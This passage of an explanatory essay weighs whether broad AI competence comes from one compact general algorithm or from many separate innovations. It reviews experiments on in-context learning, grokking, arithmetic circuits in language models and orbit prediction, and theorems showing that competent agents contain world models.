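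Defenders of the compact-mechanism view can reply that 50 innovations with so much influence are themselves a core of general intelligence. In the illustration, 59% of tasks (0.9⁵) need only those 50. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page about this disagreement, quotes a description of general intelligence from Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky wrote for. The quoted passage describes "some set of new cognitive algorithms", improvements to older ones and a bigger brain, which together helped with subproblems common to a wide variety of tasks. It doesn't specify how many new algorithms there were or which of these changes mattered most.

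This version of the view is easier to defend, but it gives up the claim that there is one procedure. If each of the 50 innovations took 200 bits to describe, all of them would fit into 10,000 bits. They would be compact in the sense of having a short description, but they would still be 50 separate innovations. Improving one would help with about 9% of tasks, whereas improving a single general algorithm could help with nearly all of them.

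Hanson considered the related claim that once enough simple tools exist, whoever finds the last general tool could overtake everyone else. He disagreed but granted that "neither view can be easily and clearly proven wrong".

A better candidate for a core is whatever combines the innovations. In the illustration, the learner could combine them freely, but something has to recognise which five a new task needs and fit them together. Every task would require that step, so even a learner with a huge stock of innovations might depend on one general procedure for using them.

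The results of Liu, Sun and colleagues give this idea some support. They predicted how quickly models would learn a composite task by looking at how the same models had learned other tasks with similar internal representations. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to have something in common that their parts lack. This could be their reliance on a general ability to combine skills, or just their greater difficulty.

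However, open models had difficulty combining skills shown in a prompt. This is evidence against a general procedure for combining skills, which should have worked on those skills too unless it was still weak. Combining skills may itself require many separate innovations, since using the result of one calculation in another has little in common with working a joke into a letter of condolence.

### Predictions that differ

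The clearest disagreement is about whether general ability arrives suddenly. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, by the blogger Thane Ruthenis, supports its all-or-nothing view of general intelligence by comparing it to Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given enough memory, which a machine either has or lacks. Shah's view predicts a long series of improvements with no sudden jump.

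A commenter pointed out that the comparison could support the opposite conclusion. Very simple machines are Turing complete, so the threshold is low, and almost everything that makes one computer more useful than another is added after that threshold is crossed. If minds are like computers in this respect, many animals may have crossed the threshold long ago, and the human advantage would come from what people have learned since.

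A commenter asked Ruthenis what the world would look like without a threshold, and Ruthenis answered that animals would sometimes succeed in ways we could never understand. The commenter replied that much of nature was incomprehensible to people at first, and that they gradually came to understand it by pooling what they knew.

Sudden gains on a single test can't settle this, because the model of Michaud and colleagues also predicts abrupt gains on individual tasks. We have to check whether many unlike abilities improve sharply at the same time. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that abilities arrived one after another, which favours the gradual view, at least for simple tasks and fairly small models. Ruthenis allows that the change inside a system could come before any visible jump, because a new general component might at first have little influence over behaviour. That makes the threshold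 claim harder to refute, but it also means ordinary tests provide little support for it.

In the same 2023 essay, Ruthenis argued that language models had only a fixed but enormous set of modules, and cited their lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence. Models have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. Either they crossed the threshold without an obvious jump, which counts against the idea that crossing it produces a sudden visible change, or a large set of modules can go much further than Ruthenis expected, which counts against the need for a general component.

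The two explanations also predict different patterns of failure. A learner with a stock of innovations should do worst on tasks that need a skill rarely seen in training, even if people find that skill easy. GPT-4's advantage on shifts of 13 fits this pattern. In the illustration with the concentrated stock, the learner lacks only one innovation for about four fifths of the tasks it can't do, so supplying a missing innovation should fix a whole group of failures and leave the others unchanged. A compact algorithm should fail more uniformly, but uneven failures wouldn't rule one out, because Ruthenis expects a general component to share control with older heuristics, which may sometimes override it.

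A third way to compare the explanations is to damage one part of the system. In the illustration, removing one of the 50 widely useful innovations would spoil about 9% of tasks, and removing one of the others would spoil about one task in 1,900. Disabling a compact general algorithm, by contrast, should harm performance on almost every task.

The reverse inference is weaker, because harm to every ability can have causes other than damage to a general algorithm. For example, a language model that can't process its prompt will fail at every task. A learner could also have spare copies of a compact algorithm, which would protect it from damage to one copy. It would be more informative to find damage that removes one kind of reasoning, such as working out causes, but leaves equally hard planning and arithmetic intact.

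## Small experiments in which the learned mechanism can be inspected

Predictions about failures and damage are hard to check in a leading language model, because outsiders don't know its training data and nobody has traced most of its workings. In a small network, researchers can choose every training task and work out in advance which answers memorisation and a general rule would each produce. Sometimes they can also follow the calculation through the weights.

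### How varied the training tasks have to be

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on small prediction problems. Each task had eight hidden numbers. To make an example, the researchers drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by its hidden number, and added up the results plus noise to get the answer. The network saw up to 15 examples from a task and had to predict the answer for the next set of inputs, without any change to its weights.

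They compared the network with two ideal strategies. One, the memoriser, keeps a list of the training tasks, weights each one by how well it fits the examples, and averages them. The other, the general rule, is ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any hidden numbers. With only one hidden number, the formula estimates it as Σxy ÷ (Σx² + σ²), where x is an input, y is its answer, and σ² is the noise variance.

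Suppose the hidden number is 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and the examples are an input of 1 with the answer 3.1 and an input of 2 with the answer 5.9. Ridge regression gives 14.9 ÷ 5.25, or about 2.84. A memoriser trained only on tasks with the hidden numbers 1 and 5 would average those two, weighted by how well each fits the examples, and get about 1.67.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks made the network more like the memoriser. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memoriser would still have scored better on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the network matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway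 between two training tasks.

So gradient descent can arrive at a general rule even when that rule doesn't give a better training score. But the new tasks came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks, which is the mildest kind of novelty. Raventós and colleagues also compared only the answers and didn't look for the formula in the weights.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested a larger gap between training and test tasks. They turned one collection of handwritten digits into thousands of tasks by scrambling the pixels with a different random formula for each task and shuffling which label went with which digit. A transformer saw 99 labelled images from a task and then had to classify the 100th.

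With few training tasks, the network memorised them. With more, it learned to identify which training task it had been given, which didn't help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough network could learn new ones from the examples, including tasks made from pictures of clothes. It classified 62% of the clothes correctly, where guessing would get 10%. A conventional network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples got 51%. Both did much worse on small colour photographs, at 19% and 15% respectively.

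The training contained only digits, but they varied greatly in form, so a critic who grants premise 1 because the training had only one subject may be granting too much. The jump from digits to clothes is also smaller than it sounds, because scrambling destroys the shapes in the images. Both collections become lists of numbers that fall into ten groups, and one method of sorting such lists into groups would work on either.

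### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch between memorising and generalising as a trade-off. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. Their formula is:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here η is the logarithm of the odds that the network memorises rather than generalises, and N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's average error is on the training tasks. ΔK measures how much more complex the memoriser is, estimated by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The constants α, γ and a third inside ΔK come from fitting the formula to real networks.

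The first term grows with training, because every example adds evidence for the strategy that fits better. The second term is constant for a fixed set of tasks. The simpler strategy therefore dominates early, but if the memoriser fits even slightly better, it eventually overtakes the simpler strategy.

Adding tasks delays the switch because it lengthens the memoriser's list, which raises ΔK, and makes the two strategies' answers more similar, which lowers ΔL. The switch happens when η is zero, at N = (ΔK ÷ γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α is 0.5 and the extra tasks double ΔK and halve ΔL, the switch takes 16 times as much training.

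Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some of their training conditions, and the formula also worked on the conditions they had left out. In all three settings, the formula's probability of memorising correlated at 0.98 or higher with how closely the networks' answers resembled the memoriser's.

These results support the claim in premise 4 that a search tends to find simple solutions first. They also show that a network can lose a general rule after learning it. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks. This conflicts with Raventós and colleagues, who found that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general rule. They saw no such drift in a small network that they trained for four times as long as usual. The difference may come from the tasks, or the drift may have been too slow to notice.

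The formula also covers only two strategies, and the simpler one was always right for new tasks. We therefore can't use it to predict what happens when the simplest strategy that fits is a shortcut.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network adds two numbers, a and b, as follows:

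1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes 2πka ÷ 113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The whole number k sets how many times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines.
3. For each possible answer c, it rotates back by the angle for c and takes the cosine. The result is 1 if c is the right answer.
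4. It does this for several values of k, adds up the results for each c, and picks the c with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because a single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 as its values of k. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

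Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the output worse, while removing everything except those five cut the average error by 70%. Of the 512 units in the network's MLP layer, 433 closely followed a wave of a single frequency.

The network memorised its training pairs in about 1,400 steps. The rotation algorithm formed over the next 8,000 steps, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Then weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Someone who had tested only the network's answers at step 9,000 would have concluded that it had merely memorised, when most of a general algorithm was already in place.

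Networks with other designs can learn the same method. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found it in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, and altered the weights to confirm that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies. But the details vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits just by changing the training settings, though it argues that these variants share one abstract algorithm.

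This is one of the clearest cases of a blind search finding a compact algorithm. However, the test used only new pairs of numbers seen in training. The network treats each of the 113 numbers as a separate symbol whose angle it had to learn from examples, so it would have no learned angle for a 114th. The result also fits the many-innovations view, in which an algorithm for one operation is an innovation.

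### Arithmetic in language models

Larger models that have learned arithmetic from ordinary text have messier mechanisms. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights. They gave each model pairs of sums and copied parts of its internal activity from one sum to the other to see which parts changed the answer. About 200 units in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

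Of these units, 91% could be matched to a simple rule. One unit becomes active in subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to give an answer in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single unit computes 226 − 68, but each unit whose rule applies makes the model slightly more likely to answer 158.

When the researchers switched off all the units for one type of rule, accuracy on sums that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. When they switched off the 25 units in each layer that best matched a particular sum, accuracy fell almost to zero. The models already used the same mechanism early in training, so it had not replaced an earlier method. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or a table of memorised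 sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion about similar models. They found that three language models store a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the position on the 10-number circle gives the last digit and the position on the 2-number circle shows whether the number is odd or even. To add two numbers, a model combines their helices into a helix for the sum, much as the small transformer adds angles.

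They tested this on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% right. In GPT-J, they replaced the activity for a number with the nearest point on a fitted helix, and this preserved most of the information the model needed for addition. Layers 14 to 18 mainly built the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 mainly turned it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers.

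Both accounts can be right, at least in part. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B were in both studies. A unit that follows a wave with period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, so one team could describe it as a heuristic for even numbers and the other as a reading from the helix. Many such units can pick out an answer together. For example, a unit that favours answers ending in 8 and another that favours answers from 150 to 159 would together single out 158.

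The main disagreement is about whether these findings describe a single method. Nikankin and colleagues think the waves explain only part of what the models do, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses at once. Some of the evidence favours a mixture of methods. For each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important units mattered only for that operation. The helix also explained addition and subtraction better than multiplication or division. The models probably have one shared way of representing numbers and partly separate machinery for each operation.

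Both studies used only numbers short enough for the model to read as a single symbol, so they don't show whether the method extrapolates to longer ones. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps. Today's leading models can do so for long sums, so their arithmetic may depend more on a written procedure than on either mechanism.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by gravity, which also governs falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it accurately predicted planets' paths, even in systems it had never seen.

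They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, using a small set of correct answers. A network that already calculated forces internally should have learned this easily, but this network's forces were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its answers, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

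The force test is one case of a general method called an inductive bias probe, which trains a network on many small, invented datasets and checks how it extends each of them to new cases. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A network that relies on positions should treat those sequences alike, whatever new task it is learning. The networks instead tended to group together positions that allowed the same next moves. That grouping was enough for their original training task, which was to predict legal moves.

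The result is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the most general theory of a subject. But the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a simple ellipse, and nothing in the training favoured Newton's account over Kepler's.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), found that the failure depends on how researchers set up the network. The original design divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated starting code, so neighbouring positions started out no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the network's internal map of space was so blurred that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without a good map, a network can't work out a force that depends on distance. In smaller tests, the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. The fitted trend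 implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues gave the network plain coordinates instead, and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. What it learned then depended on how far back it could look. With a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Two recent positions are enough for this because, over a short time step Δt:

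next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration comes from the force, which depends only on where the planet is now.

Kepler's method and Newton's are both compact and predict these orbits well, but Newton's applies to far more problems. So even if we knew that a learner's success came from a compact procedure, we wouldn't know how widely that procedure applied. The researchers also steered the network towards Newton's method by restricting the input available to it, as Wei had done for long sums and Yang and colleagues for nested arithmetic.

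### Equal scores, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other also requires each closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening one. The training data contained no strings that pass only the first rule, such as "())(".

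All 270 networks scored at least 99% on new strings like those in training. They split into groups on 1,000 strings for which counting brackets and checking their nesting give different answers. Some networks counted brackets, others checked the nesting, and a small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That heuristic would have failed on the familiar strings, so the third group evidently used a better rule there and fell back on the heuristic elsewhere. The researchers think the heuristic was left over from early in training.

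Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either the nesting rule or the counting rule, depending partly on their random starting weights. Weight decay made the choice more consistent, but it favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two. Which rule is simplest for a network therefore seems to depend on its design, which is a problem for any argument that a search will find *the* simplest rule.

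Li and colleagues could, however, often predict how a network would behave outside its training range by inspecting its components, without testing it there. Some networks had components that tracked misplaced brackets in familiar strings, and those networks usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But disabling these components showed that some had made the networks less likely to follow the rule, so a component can be a reliable sign of a mechanism without being part of it.

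### Whether explicit programs extrapolate better

If solutions extrapolate because they are compact, short computer programs should do better than neural networks outside the training range. Several earlier studies reported this. In one racing simulator, short steering programs and neural networks were trained on the same track. The programs could finish new tracks, while the networks crashed.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. On one training track, the networks had taken 54 seconds a lap and the program 61. When the researchers changed the reward to make speed count for half as much, the networks slowed to 77 seconds. About 70% to 75% of those that learned this track could also finish two new ones. All the networks that learned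 a second, harder track finished the two new tracks paired with it. But with this reward, only 13 of 30 networks learned the first training track, and only 4 of 15 learned the second.

They also revisited a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid. The learners trained on small grids and then attempted the same tasks on a 100-by-100 grid. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Task on the large grid | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with limited inputs |
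|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Marking four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The figures are from Rajabpour and colleagues. The network in the last column received its own last action and the same kind of sparse information as the programs, such as whether the next cell was clear. With so little information, it had few accidental details to rely on. This fits the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues about rules that depend on few features, and it suggests that much of the programs' earlier advantage came from their inputs.

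The automatic search hadn't found a good program, as its score of 0.45 on the small grids indicates. A short loop could mark the four corners of a grid of any size, so the low scores don't show that programs extrapolate badly.

Programs do better on ARC-style puzzles. In a controlled test with new combinations of familiar operations, the best method was a neural network that writes a program, guided by the results of running it. It outperformed a language model given extra training on each puzzle's examples. That training seemed mainly to bring out knowledge the model already had. The winning method still needed a neural network to propose the programs, so the compact programs alone don't explain its success.

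Rajabpour and colleagues recommend testing both kinds of learner on tasks that need a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Ordinary networks have trouble learning to use a stack, whereas a programming language can have one built in. Such tasks would be a fairer test of whether explicit programs have an advantage of their own.

### When a general rule wins

A learner can favour a general rule over memorising only if such a rule exists and the learner's design can express it. The variety of training tasks needed may then be modest. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of hidden numbers in each task from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from roughly 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000. Memorising enough tasks to cover the possibilities would have become impractical much sooner. Even with three levels for each hidden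 number, there are 6,561 combinations of 8 numbers and about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations of 32. This supports the compact-mechanism view, since a learner may need to see only a tiny share of the possible tasks before a general rule works better than memorising.

Increasing weight decay, which penalises complexity, also lowered the threshold, although it made the networks less accurate. Larger networks could hold longer lists, so they needed more variety before they generalised. The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a small transformer and at least 16,384 for the larger one. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that the penalty on complexity shrank quickly as they made their networks wider. A language model with billions of weights may therefore memorise a great deal before a general rule becomes worthwhile. But its training text is also far more varied, and nobody has a good way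 to count the tasks in it.

A learner that works from examples also needs memory to store what it learns from them. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of this working memory predicted success better than the number of weights did. An older type of recurrent network, with less working memory than a transformer, classified only 28% of the clothing images correctly. A network that saw one image at a time had no examples to learn from, and making it larger only let it memorise more tasks.

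Finally, whether a search finds a mechanism also depends on whether it can reach it. In the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, networks often made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps before they suddenly learned how to learn from examples. With many tasks and few examples per step, some were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. The researchers removed the delay by using the same labels in a fraction of the training examples. The networks memorised this easy case first, then learned the general method. Such easy cases let a search without foresight reach a mechanism that it would otherwise find much later or not at all. So a search finding a mechanism is weaker evidence that the mechanism is simple than premise 4 assumes.

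## What theorems establish about the inside of a broadly competent agent

Experiments on small networks show what those networks learned, while a theorem can cover every agent that meets its assumptions, whatever its design or training. The argument for a compact general algorithm needs a result that shows what must be inside an agent, given what it can do. Several theorems since 2024 do this, establishing that a sufficiently competent agent contains an accurate world model, meaning information that can be used to predict the results of its actions.

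The theorems measure competence by regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. If the best strategy would earn 10 points on average and an agent earns 9, its regret is 1.

The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 establishes only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. People often quote the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but a controller that did the same thing in every state could fit the theorem's description.

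### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, such as a drug, an infection and a fever. The agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on some of these variables. Someone then intervenes on any of the variables, for example by giving every patient the drug, or picks one of several such interventions at random. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. The proof assumes that we know the payoffs, that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables they depend on, and that no single decision is best in every possible environment.

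If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct the whole causal model of whatever affects the payoff, including the probabilities. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as when a variable has no effect on the average payoff. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

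The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic without examining the patient. With made-up payoffs, the antibiotic gains 1 point if the patient is infected and loses 0.5 if not. In ward A, every patient has had a new drug, and an unknown share *p* are still infected. In ward B, nobody is infected. We tell the doctor that the patient comes from ward A with probability *q*, and otherwise from ward B. If the doctor starts prescribing once *q* reaches 5/9, the expected gain and loss must balance there:

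5/9 × [*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*)] = 4/9 × 0.5

This gives *p* = 0.6. Because the doctor chooses optimally, 60% is the true share of infected patients and not just the doctor's opinion. Repeating this for a ward without the drug would show whether the drug affects infection. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.61, so we would know only that the share is between 55% and 67%.

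Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. They suggest this could explain how narrow training produces general competence. Training across many environments rewards learning a causal model, which the agent could then use for any other decision in the same environment. This supports premise 3, which attributes broad competence to a mechanism that doesn't depend on the details of the training tasks. But the theorem assumes near-optimal choices after every possible change to every relevant variable, and no real doctor is that adaptable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal only part of the model.

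### Agents that pursue new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent chooses its actions deterministically. For every goal of depth at most *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

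Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. The robot's first action commits it to one of two outcomes over ten pushes, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The robot achieves its goal if the outcome it committed to occurs.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than *r* |
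| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than *r* |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most *r* |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most *r* |

An optimal robot switches its bet at *r* = 3. Someone who sees this and knows nothing else about the door can work out that the door opens between 26% and 36% of the time, because any probability outside that range would have made the robot switch at a different value of *r*. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to 29.6%–30.6%. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete world model.

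A robot with a failure rate of 50% is harder to read. It can take either bet at *r* = 2 or *r* = 3, since the worse bet still has more than half the chance of the better one, so its switch could come at 2, 3 or 4. In general, if *p* is the true probability, then:

error in the estimate ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with a failure rate of 50%, goals of depth 101 determine the probability to within about 9 percentage points, and goals of depth 10,001 to within 0.9 points. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the deeper goals determine it to within about 2 points. So an agent that has some success at very long goals must have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. The exception is rare events. If an event happens 0.1% of the time, the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 50% could be 0.6 points, which is six times the true value.

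When an agent must achieve a goal with its next action, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Its choices therefore don't reveal those probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that pursues such goals perfectly needn't have a world model. This suggests that the need for a world model comes from planning over many steps, since even a very large range of one-step skills would not require one.

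The proof uses only *n* simple goals, far fewer than all the goals up to that depth. A learner that masters these simple goals has, in principle, enough information to pursue any goal in that environment. Coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge. For example, an agent might know that a falling barometer and a storm go together, and use this to plan well. To predict what happens after someone resets the barometer by hand, it also has to know whether one causes the other.

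### How far the results extend

Real agents don't meet these assumptions, but the method may still work on them. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Yet the average error of the recovered models fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports similar success with an agent controlling a simulated two-jointed arm, which had trained on only four goals and was not given a model of how the arm moves. The model recovered from the agent's estimates of future reward was very accurate, although those estimates were not. Agents that earned more reward tended to yield more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

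*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the sticky door has a 30% chance of opening on each push, and the robot can bet either that it will open on the next push or that it will stay shut for the next *s* pushes. The robot should prefer the second bet when *s* is 3, because the door has a 34% chance of staying shut that long, but not when *s* is 4, because the chance falls to 24%. From those two choices alone, an observer can infer that the door's chance of opening on each push is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

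Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided their failure rate is below 50%, and to agents that can't fully observe their environment. The second extension is weaker than it sounds. A robot with no sensors and unlimited time that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires. Its only real decision is which bet to take at the start, and for that it must know how often the door opens. It never learns where it is or whether it has won the bet. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on describing goals in terms of the true state of the world. If goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent needn't know anything about the world.

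A more serious objection is to the requirement of competence at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that for a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, no limit below 100% on the failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can multiply. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance of succeeding at each of 500 independent steps has less than 1% of the best possible chance of succeeding at all of them.

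Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on these goals must have an accurate estimate of that transition, but it can be completely wrong about others. For instance, a shopping agent may know exactly what the login and checkout buttons do but have false expectations about the rest of the site. Their certification procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge only of transitions whose probabilities the tester already knows.

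### What it means to contain a model

The word "contain" has a weak meaning in these theorems. Richens and colleagues call learning a competent policy (a rule for choosing actions) "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, because each can be approximately worked out from the other. In the same sense, a complete record of a perfect gambler's bets contains the odds of every race, even if the odds aren't written in it. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or settle what the agent knows.

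*Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about the 2024 theorem, which leaves open whether the agent represents the recovered model at all. It also questions whether the model's variables are the agent's own. We could infer a probability of infection from the doctor's choices because we had already divided the world into drugs and infections, but the doctor may think in different terms. The recovery procedure also assumes unlimited, exact answers about what the agent would do, which nobody can get from a real system.

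The inference can also fail in the other direction, because an agent may have an excellent world model but plan badly with it. Much of what the model contains might then not show in the agent's choices.

### Whether generalisation requires exactness

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. In their view, an approximation fitted to the data is not enough, however accurate it is.

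Their clearest evidence comes from a common type of network that can only compute functions made of straight pieces. If such a network learns *x*² between −3 and 3, it continues its last straight piece beyond that range, so at 6 it outputs about 27 instead of 36. But it can learn the absolute value of *x*, which has two straight pieces, and extrapolate it almost perfectly. The training data must also cover every bend in the function. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth can't reproduce the other 47, even though it could represent all fifty.

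These are real predictions about what particular designs can do. The general claim is a proposed criterion, not a theorem, and much of it follows from its definitions. Rocha and colleagues call a representation structurally equivalent to a process when its parts and operations map onto those of the process, so that the two agree "by construction over the whole domain". If generalising also means agreeing exactly, the claim is nearly a tautology.

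A program can square any whole number n without multiplying, by adding the first n odd numbers. For n = 3, it computes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. If this program counts as structurally equivalent to one that multiplies n by itself, then structural equivalence means little more than always getting the right answer. If it doesn't count, the criterion is false, because the program generalises perfectly without being equivalent.

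The claim is also too strong if generalising only means doing well on new cases. Richens and Everitt proved that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret in a changed environment. Rocha and colleagues describe a network that handles entirely new graphs using approximate scores. They say that high accuracy on new data wouldn't refute their claim. A counterexample would have to agree exactly under a change chosen by an adversary. Even then, anyone could reclassify the counterexample as structurally equivalent.

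Exactness has a practical advantage in long calculations because small errors can grow. If each step doubles the error, an error of 0.0001 exceeds 50 after 19 steps. This may explain why some systems that are nearly perfect at single steps fail at long chains of them.

### Accurate models that are not compact

None of these results requires the world model to be small. If an enormous table, like the one in Block's machine, listed a near-optimal action for every situation and goal, its choices would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem. The table would therefore contain an accurate world model in the theorem's sense. As with Block's machine, limited storage would rule out such a table but would not rule out a large collection of separate rules.

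The length of the shortest accurate model depends partly on the world. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 20), and if they are random, there is little pattern that would allow a shorter model. A board with a million squares where every move follows the same rule has an accurate model a few lines long. But an agent could have learned that board square by square, and its choices would reveal the same probabilities as if it had learned the rule.

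*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy in a world with *n* states and *m* actions contains *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about that world. For a million states and four actions, that is 2 million bits. But mutual information is an average over possible worlds, so an agent might need much less information in a world with simple laws.

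Exactness doesn't guarantee compactness either. One system that meets the criterion of Rocha and colleagues can store who is whose parent as a table of ones and zeros, then apply a short rule to work out exactly who is whose grandparent. For a million people, the table has a trillion entries.

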